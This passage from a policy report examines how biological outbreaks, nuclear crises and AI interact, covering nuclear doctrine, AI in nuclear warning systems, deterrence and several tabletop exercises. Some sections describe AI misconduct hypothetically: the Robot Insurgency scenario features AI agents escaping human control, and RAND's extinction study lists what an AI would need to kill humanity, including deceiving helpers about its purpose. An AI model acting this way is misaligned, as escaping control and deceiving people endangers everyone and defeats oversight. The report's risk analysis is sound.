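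These cases offer limited reassurance, because the accusers may not have believed their own claims and neither government was fighting the other directly. Non-nuclear retaliation, such as bombing a suspected weapons laboratory, could also start a nuclear crisis. The invasion of Iraq showed that mistaken beliefs about unconventional weapons can help start a war. The Federation of American Scientists lists public attribution among actions that are hard to undo, since a leader who withdraws an accusation may look weak.

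A nuclear crisis could also worsen a biological one. Governments on the brink of war would probably stop sharing virus samples and treat hospital figures as military secrets. That would make it harder for doctors to control the outbreak and for investigators to show that it was natural.

### What nuclear-armed states have said

Official doctrine gives some idea of whether a government would consider a nuclear response. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Declared Nuclear Policies by NPT NWSs* (2026) collects statements by the five countries that the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises as nuclear-weapon states.

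| State | Declared policy | Nuclear response to a biological attack |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | May respond to nuclear weapons or "other types of weapons of mass destruction" used against its territory, allies or forces abroad | Expressly possible |
| United States | May respond in extreme circumstances to "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks" | Possible if the attack is serious enough |
| United Kingdom | Will not use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear NPT members that keep to the treaty, but may review this if biological or chemical threats require it | Left open |
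| France | Deters any state's aggression against its vital interests, "whether nuclear or otherwise" | Deliberately left open |
| China | Will not use nuclear weapons first "at any time and under any circumstances" | Ruled out |

India, which is outside the treaty, has said since 2003 that it may retaliate with nuclear weapons for a major biological or chemical attack.

The American wording comes from a 2018 review. *US May Consider Nuclear Response to 'Extreme' Non-Nuclear Attack* (2018), a news report on the review's release, gave biological and chemical attacks as examples of what the wording covered. The Biden administration's 2022 review also allowed for nuclear first use after a non-nuclear strategic attack, according to the Arms Control Association's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push*. In March 2026 Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, told senators that the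 2018 policy was "very good" and that he planned no formal replacement, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *U.S. Won’t Update Nuclear Posture Review* (2026) reported. He is instead leading a less formal review of nuclear strategy, according to the Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026).

Russia's nuclear doctrine from late 2024 sets no minimum size for a biological attack that could prompt a nuclear response. It requires "reliable data" before Russia responds to a missile launch, but has no such wording for attacks with weapons of mass destruction. This difference may be only a matter of drafting, but the Russian government could claim that its doctrine allowed a nuclear response to a small outbreak of disputed origin.

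Doctrine is a poor guide to what leaders would do. Before the 1991 Gulf War, American officials hinted that they might use nuclear weapons if Iraq attacked with chemical or biological ones. James Baker, then secretary of state, later wrote that he had deliberately left this impression, although President George H. W. Bush had already decided against nuclear retaliation. Iraq had biological weapons but did not use them. The threat may have deterred Saddam Hussein, but he had other reasons for restraint, and analysts can't tell from one case which of them mattered.

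### Illness among the people who run nuclear forces

Disease could also affect a nuclear crisis without anyone blaming a rival for the outbreak. An outbreak could spread through missile crews, submarine bases or command posts and leave commanders short of qualified people. They may then fear that the rival will strike while they are weak, or the rival may see an opportunity to strike. This scenario assumes that people fall ill faster than commanders can replace them, and that at least one side believes the shortage matters.

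The best-known evidence comes from the USS *Theodore Roosevelt*, an American aircraft carrier that had an outbreak of COVID-19 in March 2020. Doctors reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that 1,271 of its 4,779 crew members, about 27 per cent, tested positive. The ship spent roughly two months out of action at Guam. A few weeks later, more than 1,000 of about 1,760 people aboard the French carrier *Charles de Gaulle* tested positive, and the ship went home early. The French carrier can launch aircraft armed with nuclear missiles, though it does not normally carry the missiles in peacetime.

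A pandemic can also incapacitate the leaders who control nuclear weapons. Only the prime minister can authorise the use of British nuclear weapons, and in April 2020 Boris Johnson spent three nights in intensive care with COVID-19. The foreign secretary, Dominic Raab, stood in for him, but ministers would not say who held the nuclear authority. They may have had a good arrangement, but a rival could not have known that, and this uncertainty might deter an attack or encourage one.

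None of these cases shows that disease disabled a nuclear force. The *Roosevelt* has nuclear reactors, but American carriers have not carried nuclear weapons since the early 1990s. The ship's captain wrote that the whole crew could sail and fight if war required it, and asked to move people ashore because the country was at peace. Only 23 of the patients went to hospital, and one died. There is no public sign that a rival tried to take advantage.

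Nuclear forces also have some protection that an aircraft carrier lacks. A missile submarine that leaves port with a healthy crew is isolated for weeks, and Britain always keeps at least one at sea. In 2020 the American and Canadian command that watches for missile attack moved some of its staff into a bunker inside Cheyenne Mountain, away from their colleagues.

Isolation works less well against a disease with a long incubation period, because crew members who seem healthy could carry it aboard. It also can't last indefinitely, since every crew eventually needs relief. Small specialised teams are also vulnerable. Suppose a command post needs four different specialists and 27 per cent of the people in each speciality are ill at once. If illness strikes at random, a given team has only a 28 per cent chance of being complete (0.73⁴). Commanders can form new teams from the healthy people, provided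 that they work near one another and have the right training. This example assumes a faster outbreak than the one on the *Roosevelt*, where the 27 per cent built up over several weeks.

The *Roosevelt* outbreak therefore shows only that disease can take a major warship out of normal service. We can't infer from it how a country with few submarines, or an anxious leader, would react to a deadlier disease. Russia's doctrine allows nuclear use if an adversary damages infrastructure that Russian nuclear forces need in order to respond. Counting sick officers as infrastructure would strain that wording, but a government that already suspected an attack might read it that way.

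### AI and the time to decide

Nuclear command systems (NC3) already rely on computers to collect and sort warnings. More advanced AI could bring in information faster, but it could also make a false warning look convincing or make officials feel they must respond just as fast. A false warning would lead to nuclear use only if people trusted it and acted before anyone found the mistake.

The Federation of American Scientists cites a false alarm in 1983, when Soviet satellites indicated an American missile attack. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, decided that the warning was wrong, partly because he expected a real attack to involve more than a handful of missiles. He also knew that the system was new. People under pressure often defer to a machine that seems more capable than they are, a tendency known as automation bias. An officer who received only a confident summary might have fewer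 grounds for doubt.

AI could also make checking one kind of sensor against another less reliable. If satellites and radar each have a one in 1,000 chance of giving a false alarm in some period, and their errors are independent, the chance that both do is one in a million. But if one AI program interprets both sets of data, the errors can share a source, as they did in the estimates of Iraq's weapons. The same mistake could then cause a second alarm that seems to confirm the first, and the chance of both false alarms could be as high as one in 1,000.

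An outbreak might make such errors more likely, because short-staffed command posts would have more reason to depend on automated summaries. A program that monitors a rival's forces might also classify the effects of disease as preparations for war, since both could involve empty barracks, cancelled leave or a sudden vaccination campaign. No public case shows this happening, but analysts could test for it with artificial data.

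AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that governments are unlikely to let a machine decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Political leaders usually trust their own judgement, and authoritarian ones are especially unwilling to share power. There is no record of past nuclear wars to train a system on, and an enemy might trick it with false data. Armed forces also have little need for AI in this role, because nuclear weapons are mostly meant for large targets that planners chose long ago. The United States and China agreed in 2024 that humans should control the decision.

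The article also cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related procurement requests from the Chinese military, which found none for nuclear decisions. This is weaker evidence, because a military is unlikely to advertise its most secret projects. The Soviet Union is a better test because it had an unusually strong motive to automate. It feared that an American strike would kill its leaders before they could respond. It considered a fully automatic system for retaliation, but chose one, called Perimeter, that left the final step to officers in a bunker.

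According to AI Frontiers, AI also makes people more likely to make a terrible decision themselves, because it intensifies arms races, adds to misperception and speeds up weapons. Leaders of nuclear-armed countries, including the United States and Pakistan, have already reacted to AI-generated images and shared them online. A fake video of soldiers releasing a pathogen could do more damage during an outbreak, when frightened people would be looking for an explanation.

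The article gives 15 to 30 minutes as the traditional time for checking a missile warning, and less than ten minutes for some manoeuvring hypersonic weapons. The shorter figure probably doesn't apply to every country, since satellites can detect the rocket that launches such a weapon even when ground radar sees it late. Still, having time to check and reconsider does matter. During the Cuban missile crisis, American officials proposed many of their most dangerous options in the first days and had time to reject them.

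Russia's doctrine makes reliable warning especially important. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) notes that the conditions for nuclear use now include verified information about a large-scale launch of cruise missiles, drones and other aircraft towards Russia. Many of these are also used in conventional war, so an automated system would have to determine the purpose of an attack as well as whether it was real.

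Governments can give themselves more time. The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026) recommends keeping some weapons at lower readiness, testing hotlines regularly and giving notice of exercises. It also recommends that leaders know when AI has produced an assessment and be free to disregard it. Hotlines are the most useful of these measures in an outbreak, because a government could use one to ask about a disease before accusing anyone. Lower readiness is harder to achieve, since a government that fears a surprise attack will want its weapons ready.

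### Armament from fear of a rival's AI

A biological arms race could begin even if AI gave nobody a better weapon. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump-Xi Summit*, published in September 2026, Nathan Paxton argued that perceptions of AI may matter more than what it can actually do. American politicians and company leaders say the United States must stay ahead in AI and keep China from sharing the gains. Some also say AI could end humanity. Chinese leaders who hear both claims might conclude that the United States is seeking a dangerous weapon, whatever Washington says about its intentions.

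The argument draws on Robert Jervis, a political scientist who studied how leaders misread each other. He found that leaders generally assume the worst about a rival and that suspicion spreads from one subject to another. Economic rivalry over AI could therefore make China more suspicious of American biological research. If China expanded its own research in response, the United States might take that as proof of a weapons programme. Analysts call this a security dilemma, in which each side's defensive measures look threatening to the other.

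Biological research is particularly prone to mistaken suspicion because the same work can serve a vaccine or a weapon. A survey covering a century, cited in Paxton's collection, found 44 countries suspected of pursuing biological weapons. Eighteen of them probably never had a programme, and three more only considered one.

False beliefs have also helped start real programmes. Britain and the United States developed biological weapons during the Second World War partly because they feared German ones, but Germany had done little offensive work. After the United States gave up its programme in 1969, the Soviet Union greatly expanded its own. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the Soviet programme, later wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were lying. These cases are the best evidence for Paxton's argument, although the Soviet leadership had other motives and Alibek had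 left for the United States by the time he wrote.

A sceptic could reply that frightened governments have better options than biological weapons, which are slow and unpredictable, as Paxton acknowledges. A contagious one could also spread back to the country that released it. China could respond to American AI by building more data centres or missiles. Jervis's theory also can't show what Chinese leaders believe now.

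The Soviet programme shows that a government may pursue biological weapons even when their military value is doubtful, especially if secrecy keeps critics out. A state could also alarm its rivals without building a weapon, simply by enlarging its defensive laboratories and refusing to explain them. Russia's doctrine lists an adversary's possession of weapons of mass destruction among the dangers that its nuclear forces exist to counter. Britain says it may revise its nuclear assurances if biological threats or comparable new technologies make it necessary. Suspicion about laboratories could therefore change nuclear policy before anyone became ill.

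Fear of AI itself might lead to a confrontation more quickly. China has long deterred the United States with far fewer warheads, now about 600 against 3,700, according to AI Frontiers. It needs only enough to inflict damage that an attacker would not accept. By contrast, many leaders fear that even a small lead in AI could become permanent. The Federation of American Scientists warns that a government with this belief might try to disrupt a rival's AI facilities before the lead grew. An attack on a data centre would be a direct clash between nuclear powers, whether or not the fear was justified.

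### Punishment and resilience

The threat of punishment has been central to nuclear deterrence, largely because a missile launch is hard to hide. Satellites detect the launch, radar tracks the missile, and few countries could have fired it. The target also can't do much to limit the damage, since one warhead can destroy the centre of a city. The ability to strike back has to survive an attack, which is why countries put missiles on submarines.

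A biological attack reverses most of these conditions. DiEuliis and Giordano (2026) note in *Defining the Palette of Biodeterrence* that a state can hide its preparations inside legitimate science, that the effects may be delayed or ambiguous, and that the attacker can be hard to identify. But vaccines, treatment and early detection can greatly reduce the harm.

Suppose an attacker values success at 100 points and has a 60 per cent chance of achieving it, for an expected gain of 60. Punishment would mean a loss of 500 points. If the attack is biological and the victim has only a 10 per cent chance of identifying and punishing the attacker, the expected loss is 50, so the attack looks worthwhile.

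| Situation | Expected gain | Expected punishment | Balance for the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological attack | 60 | 50 | +10 |
| Biological attack, attribution twice as likely | 60 | 100 | −40 |
| Biological attack, resilience halves the gain | 30 | 50 | −20 |
| Missile attack, 95 per cent chance of punishment | 60 | 475 | −415 |

Either better attribution or greater resilience would make the biological attack unattractive. For the missile attack, the threat of punishment is already so strong that resilience would add little.

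American officials want to use both approaches against biological weapons. Robert Kadlec of the Pentagon said in March 2026 that anyone who used biological weapons "will regret their choice", as Tune reported. He did not say whether the response might be nuclear. The accompanying framework includes preparing for an attack, trying to limit adversaries' expertise and trying to identify those responsible.

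Lewis, in Paxton's collection, estimates that effective attribution would reduce future biological weapons activity worldwide by 10 to 25 per cent. Lewis reasons that perhaps half of the appeal of these weapons comes from the chance to use them secretly, and that attribution could remove at most half of that, which gives the upper limit of 25 per cent. Lewis makes clear that these are guesses, but they show why attribution is not enough on its own. It does not deter a terrorist group that wants the credit, or a state that openly keeps biological weapons as a cheaper substitute for nuclear ones.

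Deterrence by resilience, the approach of Sherwood-Randall's team at Harvard, has limits too. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues in the same collection that biological defences are generally weak, and that relying on them for deterrence may encourage states and terrorists to seek biological weapons. A government that boasts about its readiness and then handles an ordinary epidemic badly would reveal its weaknesses to an enemy. Resilience also does little to deter someone who mainly wants to cause fear, because even a small outbreak might do that.

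Resilience helps most when nobody knows what caused an outbreak. A government that punishes the wrong country may start a war, but hospitals, tests and vaccines prepared for an attack are still useful if the outbreak proves to be natural. Good care also gives leaders more time to investigate, because they face less pressure to act while the death toll is low. During a nuclear standoff, these benefits are probably a stronger argument for resilience than its ability to deter an attacker.

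A government that builds resilience in secret can still alarm a rival. In Sherwood-Randall's scenario, the hostile state vaccinates its own population before releasing a disease, so an unexplained vaccination campaign could look like the first stage of an attack. Rivals would have less reason to suspect an attack if the government announced the campaign, explained its purpose and offered the vaccine to other countries.

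## Scenario studies and tabletop exercises

Analysts have to guess what officials would do in a crisis. In a tabletop exercise, participants play the decision-makers in an invented crisis, and the organisers record what they choose. A scenario study also starts from an invented story, but it has no players, and analysts work out whether the events could happen.

### How an exercise works

RAND runs a series of exercises called Infinite Potential, about crises involving advanced AI. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe the design in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*. A facilitator leads 10 to 16 people through a two-hour discussion that requires no preparation. Some groups play the senior officials who advise the US president on national security, while others answer as themselves. Those playing officials represent the interests of their assigned post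 but don't have to imitate anyone who has held it. The scenario is set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like today's.

The organisers release information in stages:

1. An expert briefs the players on the first reports of a crisis. They discuss what it means and consider options that their fictional staff have prepared.
2. The story moves on, usually for the worse. After a second briefing, the players decide what to do next.
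3. The players look back at their first decisions. Some groups also discuss what could have prevented the crisis.

A notetaker records what the players ask for and what their discussion implies they need. RAND analysts then compare the notes from several runs, looking for the judgements that decisions depended on, the capabilities players wanted and the plans they thought the government should write. The analysts have to interpret some of what they read. For example, if a group argues for half an hour about who launched an attack, an analyst may record a need for faster attribution, even if some players thought the answer would come too late to matter.

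The short format makes the exercises easy to repeat. Girven, who works on the series, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, with more than 1,400 player hours. The main difference between runs is the players, but RAND also made small changes to the Robot Insurgency scenario and its options to sharpen later discussions. A difference between two groups could therefore come from the players or from these changes.

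Organisers can also run exercises in different countries. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each country, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members in a scenario where criminals had used a fictional AI model for cyberattacks.

### An escaped virus and a race for weapons

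RAND's main exercise on biology is Viral Uplift. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten runs of the exercise, in which 119 senior officials, analysts and specialists took part. In the scenario, someone accidentally releases a virus that AI helped to create, causing a global pandemic, while several states and non-state groups race to acquire similar weapons. The players had to manage a public health emergency and an arms race at the same time, which few exercises require.

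What they recommended depended on how they answered four questions:

- Does AI make existing biological threats somewhat worse, or does it change them completely?
- Should the government restrict AI models or concentrate on the people and states most likely to misuse them?
- At what point should the United States threaten or punish an adversary, and when would that escalate the crisis?
- How much scientific and commercial progress is it worth giving up for security?

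The first two questions are probably linked. Someone who thinks AI only helps capable attackers work faster has good reason to watch those attackers. Restrictions on the models make more sense to someone who thinks AI will create many new attackers.

The players gave the highest priority to better biological surveillance and early warning. They also wanted closer monitoring of who was acquiring weapons, and more intelligence and counterintelligence work. Shenk and colleagues concluded that the government could develop these capabilities in advance, together with plans for using them.

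Surveillance may have come first because it is useful however an official answers the four questions, and it helps with natural outbreaks too. But the scenario also features a pandemic that nobody stopped in time, so players had an obvious reason to want early warning. If the scenario had started with the discovery of a secret weapons programme, intelligence might have come first.

### The exercise in Munich

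The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) held an exercise with the Munich Security Conference in February 2025. *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe* (Severance, O’Prey and colleagues, 2025) describes a single session with 14 players. In the scenario, an extremist group with apocalyptic aims and trained scientists poses as a biotechnology company. It uses biological AI tools to engineer a virus, then releases it in the fictional country of Ankovia.

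The scenario has three stages. On 15 July 2026 there are 54,712 cases and 821 deaths, and scientists see signs that the pathogen was engineered. Four weeks later there are 363,333 cases and 9,715 deaths, and investigators have identified the group. By August 2027 the totals are 856,763,136 cases and 60,206,021 deaths. These exact figures are outputs of a model that Deloitte built for the exercise.

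In the last stage the players joined a fictional commission of inquiry. They assessed six ways to prevent the misuse of biological AI tools by how well each would work, how feasible it was and how much it would hold back science. The Munich players mostly discussed how to prevent the next emergency, whereas RAND's players had to advise a president during one.

The players agreed that the scenario was plausible, and none wanted to wait and see. They most favoured managed access, which means letting people use the most powerful tools only after checking who they are and why they want them. They thought it would be moderately to highly effective and feasible. They were less sure about building automatic screening into the tools, and one player said current versions "aren't very good".

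The players disagreed about how much AI changes the threat. Some stressed that attackers would still need materials, equipment and practical skill. One argued that states need AI less because they already have the expertise. Another thought AI would give more help to non-state attackers and to government defenders.

NTI published the names of the 14 players. Two worked for Twist Bioscience, a company that makes synthetic DNA, one of them as chief executive. Several players praised the DNA industry's voluntary screening of customers and orders as a model for AI developers. People from the industry know how its screening works, but a panel without them might have trusted self-regulation less.

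### Who launched the attack?

RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise tests attribution more directly than the other two, though it involves no biological weapon. In the first stage, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who did it. A week later, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control were responsible and are spreading through computer systems worldwide.

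Before the players knew who was responsible, they found that the best response to one culprit would rule out the best response to another. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to prevent further Chinese action, for example around Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted China to join an international coalition. If an AI system had escaped human control, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks.

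The players favoured more aggressive action because they were uncertain about further attacks. They also looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of essential services and military communications. Resilience also makes sense in an outbreak of unknown origin, because it is useful whatever the cause.

Smith and colleagues report how many groups raised each point. All four groups wanted a private channel to China for discussing an escaped AI system, and a way to attack that system. Two discussed how the public would react, but could not agree whether civilians should destroy dangerous machines. Only one group pointed out that the AI agents would probably have compromised ordinary communications, an important point because it could have made many of the other plans unworkable.

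| | Viral Uplift | Munich exercise | Robot Insurgency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 10 | 1 | 4 |
| Players | 119 | 14 | 50 |
| Cause of the crisis | Accidental release of an AI-generated virus | Extremists release an engineered virus | AI agents escape human control |
| A leading request | Biological surveillance and early warning | Managed access to biological AI tools | Rapid attribution |

Each request in the last row fits the crisis the designers chose. The players may have been right each time, but the three exercises can't show which measure should be funded first.

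The mix of players also varied between groups. About two-thirds of the 50 people in Robot Insurgency were analysts from RAND and other research organisations. Nine of the 12 people in the third group were junior analysts, while those in the fourth were all current or former officials. When groups this different want the same thing, their agreement is more convincing than it would be among four similar groups.

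### RAND's study of human extinction

In May 2025 RAND published a scenario study, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Its lead author, Michael Vermeer, explains the method in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* A scientist, an engineer and a mathematician started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and tried to disprove it. They asked whether an AI system could kill everyone, not whether it would want to. They gave no probability of extinction because they doubted that such forecasts were much use to policymakers.

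Nobody played a role in the RAND study that The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) calls a wargame. In an exercise, the organisers keep the scenario much the same and watch how different people respond. Vermeer's team instead examined different scenarios and asked whether physical limits would stop them. Such calculations can help show whether nuclear weapons could kill everyone, but they can't help show whether a president would ask China for help.

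The team found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction through nuclear war. Even if it launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, some people would probably survive. The fires would put less ash into the air than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs did, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all farmland.

The team could not rule out extinction through disease. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. The main obstacle to extinction would be isolated communities, which an AI system would also have to reach. Vermeer's article goes slightly further than the report and describes pandemics as a plausible extinction threat.

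Geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, came closest to disproving the hypothesis. Some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and last for centuries. The team thought that a quantity weighing less than the plastic people make in a year could make the Earth uninhabitable. But it was unclear what AI would contribute, apart from organising the production and hiding it.

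According to Vermeer, an AI system would need four things to succeed by any of these routes: extinction as a goal, control of the necessary physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding its purpose, and a way to keep running after the people who maintained it had died.

The team examined each route separately but acknowledged that a capable adversary might combine them. In passages quoted by The Sociable, the report notes that a disease might not have to be as deadly if nuclear weapons were used against the survivors. A small remaining population would also be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. This is convergence in the sense used here, because two dangers that people could survive separately might be fatal together. The team's three separate findings don't establish how likely that is.

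The Existential Risk Observatory objected in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* that an advanced AI system need not use any of the three routes. It might take control first and kill people later, by any means and over any period. The Observatory cites the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed about 1,150 people, after which a country of nine million surrendered. The comparison is weak because the Netherlands was also facing an invading army. But the criticism of the method is sound, because ruling out one route and doubting two others does not rule out the rest.

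A reader replied that the critics should name a strategy RAND had missed, which is a fair request because one good counterexample would disprove the team's hypothesis. The Observatory doubts that people can predict the plans of something much more intelligent than they are, and if it is right, no scenario study could settle the question.

### What exercises are good at finding

An exercise can uncover a real problem even if its scenario never happens. Players in Robot Insurgency did not know which infrastructure was most vulnerable, how to disconnect it safely, or whether the government could get companies to shut down particular machines. Those gaps also matter in an ordinary cyberattack. Lawyers and engineers can easily check afterwards whether the legal authority or a safe way to disconnect exists. Sometimes it will exist and the players did not know about it, which is easier to fix than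 a missing one.

Exercises also reveal conflicting priorities. During the outbreak in the earlier NTI exercise described in *Spreading Plague*, players disagreed about how much attention and money to devote to finding the attackers, which might deter another attack. Officials can support both finding the attackers and controlling the outbreak in principle, but an exercise can make them decide how to divide the same staff between the two.

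The conflict is sharper when two crises happen together. Pandora Report (2026), a biodefense newsletter, describes a military logistics wargame whose last turn combined attacks on airports in several American cities with a biological incident. Players had to meet civilian and military medical needs at the same time. Separate exercises on the airport attacks and the biological incident could each have assumed the same doctors and aircraft were available without anyone noticing.

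Specialists may also learn what people in other fields need from them. Johns Hopkins APL's *Going Viral* (2023) reports on a two-day exercise about a cyberattack on the biological industries. The exercise brought together several dozen people from public health, cybersecurity, law and other fields to look for weaknesses and suggest remedies. Exercises like this are useful for listing problems, but the list will depend on who attends.

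### What designers decide in advance

The designers of a tabletop exercise can make its outcome inevitable. Genetic Literacy Project's *Gaming for catastrophe* (2019) describes an exercise in a Washington hotel ballroom where players debated closing the borders and sharing out scarce medical resources. Their decisions made little difference, and its conclusion is that the world is defenceless. But players can't discover that a defence works if the organisers have decided beforehand that nothing will stop the disease.

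The Munich exercise has a similar weakness. In the foreword to NTI's report, the two co-chairs write that the scenario "exposed the devastating consequences" of misuse, but the designers had written those consequences into the story. The players' agreement that the attack was plausible is better evidence, because they could have rejected it. It is still an expert judgement with no number attached, so "plausible" could mean a chance of one in ten or one in 10,000. The players also made that judgement after watching realistic news reports of a pandemic.

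In *Robot Insurgency*, RAND chose to emphasise the loss of control over AI, which is reasonable if the aim is to prepare for it. The organisers introduced the subject, so the players' interest in escaped AI systems is not a sign that such an escape is likely.

A tabletop exercise cannot show how likely its scenario is, however many people take part. Suppose four groups out of ten recommend retaliation. That suggests a 40 per cent chance of such a recommendation if the crisis happens. The chance of both the crisis and the recommendation in a given year is 0.4 per cent if the crisis has a 1 per cent chance of happening, but 0.004 per cent if it has a 0.01 per cent chance. The exercise gives no reason to prefer either estimate. Even the 40 per cent figure may not hold in a real crisis, because the players know that nobody will die as a result of their choice.

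Organisers sometimes recommend more than their method can support. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios*, based on one full-day exercise with the Canadian government, calls its findings preliminary but urges governments to act immediately on the most challenging scenarios. Acting early can be sensible when a measure is cheap and useful in many situations. For an expensive measure, officials also need to know how likely the danger is. Otherwise they risk diverting money to imagined attacks from defences against weapons that people already use, a problem Arnold and Mauroni complain about.

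Similar conclusions from different exercises may also reflect shared funders and researchers. Open Philanthropy paid for the Munich exercise and also donates to the RAND centre behind Robot Insurgency, though RAND states that donors have no influence over its findings. Vermeer worked on both Robot Insurgency and the extinction study. These links don't make the results wrong, but they do mean the results are not independent.

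Exercises do not necessarily improve performance. RAND's *Bioterrorism Preparedness Training and Assessment Exercises for Local Public Health Agencies* found that health agencies used tabletop exercises much more after the attacks of 2001, although the evidence for them was sparse. Organisers had not properly tested many of the exercises, and few exercises gave agencies a way to measure their performance.

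### Repeated runs, varied stories and control groups

Repeating an exercise shows whether a result depends on one unusual group, but four unanimous runs are not good evidence that most similar groups would agree. If groups like those in Robot Insurgency each had only a 47 per cent chance of asking for a channel to China, all four would still ask about 5 per cent of the time (0.47⁴). Ten unanimous runs would be good evidence, because each group would need about a 74 per cent chance of asking for all ten to ask that often.

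The number of players can give a false impression of precision, because people in the same discussion influence each other. If the views of players within a group had a correlation of 0.3, the 119 people in Viral Uplift would provide about as much information as 28 people with independent views.

Running more games doesn't correct a bias that all the games share. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Shenk, Girven and colleagues, 2026) draws on 26 games, and players in nearly all of them warned about AI displacing workers. This is hardly surprising, because the games were about AI causing economic and social disruption. RAND also recruits some players through the recommendations of people it has already invited, and the two groups may share the same concerns.

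Varying the scenario would help with this. Smith and colleagues suggest giving future players a quick way to identify the attacker, or better-protected infrastructure, to see how much each helps. For Viral Uplift, the most useful variation might be a natural virus, with no mention of AI. If surveillance were still the players' top request, that request would have little to do with AI. Requests that appeared only in the AI version would be more informative about AI's effect.

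Some versions should also end well. In the Munich exercise and Robot Insurgency, the worst suspicions prove correct, so a player who urges patience looks foolish by the second stage. An exercise about an outbreak during a nuclear standoff could have several endings, including one in which the outbreak is natural and the rival is innocent. Designers could choose the ending at random and keep it from the facilitator until the players have made their first decisions.

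Exercises with control groups could test convergence directly. An earlier RAND study for the US Air Force found that a single technology was rarely the decisive cause when deterrence failed, and that the risk was greatest when several technologies acted together. Exercises that change only one thing might miss such effects. Organisers could instead randomly assign groups to a nuclear standoff with an outbreak or to the same standoff without one.

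Suppose ten groups played each version, and seven groups with the outbreak and two without it recommended putting nuclear forces on higher alert. If the outbreak made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 7 per cent of the time. The result would be suggestive but not conclusive, and organisers would want more groups. Twenty runs with 12 people each would take 480 player hours, about a third of the hours that, by Girven's count, RAND had already put into its series. Getting enough senior officials to attend would probably be harder than paying for the runs.

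AI players could make it practical to run a wargame hundreds of times. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) describe a wargame in which AI systems played two nuclear-armed countries with a long-standing border dispute. As their title suggests, they don't yet know why AI players escalate. Until someone does, such games are better for finding faults in a scenario before people play it, or for studying AI systems that might advise a government, than for predicting what human leaders would do.

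## How the findings enter biodefense policy

Officials who accept that biological, nuclear and technological risks affect each other still have to decide who should handle them. A government can give one office a combined budget, or keep separate specialist programmes and make them coordinate. The United States has a single strategy for all biological dangers, but many departments carry it out.

### One office or many

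The White House's *National Biodefense Strategy and Implementation Plan* (2022) covers natural, accidental and deliberate outbreaks together. In *Biodefense Blind Spot*, Nabi (2026) counts five goals spread over fifteen agencies with overlapping powers. The health department leads the response to pandemics, the Defense Department handles biological weapons, and the Agriculture Department protects crops and livestock. In a memorandum issued with the strategy, the president gave the national security adviser oversight and told departments to make biodefense a priority in their budgets, HSToday reported. Each department still kept its own budget.

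The case for a single office is that much of the preparation is the same whatever causes an outbreak. Someone who saw every budget could notice that two departments were relying on the same vaccine factory, or that neither was paying for something both needed. Paul Friedrichs, who ran the White House pandemic office under President Biden, and colleagues have proposed a White House Office of Biopreparedness that could combine federal biopreparedness spending in one plan for Congress (republished by The Republic of Agora, 2026). The Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* would instead put the national security adviser in charge. That adviser also deals with nuclear crises and so might be the first to see that an outbreak and a military alert were connected.

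Nabi thinks the common approach made sense until AI made it easier to design agents that defeat defences built for natural disease. Disease surveillance looks for variants of known pathogens in patient samples, but the first sign of an attack might be an unusual order for DNA or equipment. Stockpiled treatments may not work against a disease engineered to resist them. To deter attacks, a government also has to be able to identify who is responsible, which doctors don't need to do to fight a natural outbreak.

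These differences are real, though they matter much more for intelligence and attribution than for hospitals. The article's own figures cast doubt on Nabi's other argument, that pandemic spending crowds out defences against deliberate attack. Nabi puts pandemic preparedness at about $20 billion in fiscal year 2024, and cites a recommendation of $8–10 million a year for the federal office that tests AI models and related work. Even $10 million is only 0.05 per cent of the pandemic money, so a shortage of funds is probably not why officials have neglected AI testing.

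Arnold and Mauroni argue that vague use of the word "biothreat" lets the Pentagon use money meant for defence against weapons to address natural disease. In *USANCA's Fever Dream to Manage Biodefense*, Mauroni (2026) complains that people promote impressive new schemes while ignoring how the government already deals with biological threats. The article also mentions a recent agreement between the Pentagon's Robert Kadlec and the director of the National Institutes of Health to develop treatments, tests and protective equipment together, which suggests that two organisations can share a task without merging.

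Neither arrangement is safe from political change. By the end of Biden's term, as many as 30 White House staff worked on biological security. After President Trump returned, at times nobody did so full-time, according to former officials quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise* (2026). Congress had set up the White House pandemic office by law, but the administration removed all its staff and revived it only when Ebola spread in Africa in spring 2026. The administration also cut specialist offices in several departments. *Biosecurity 2026* (Buchanan, Graham and colleagues, 2026), the summary of the Livermore workshop, describes how White House interest has repeatedly risen and fallen over nearly 30 years and six administrations.

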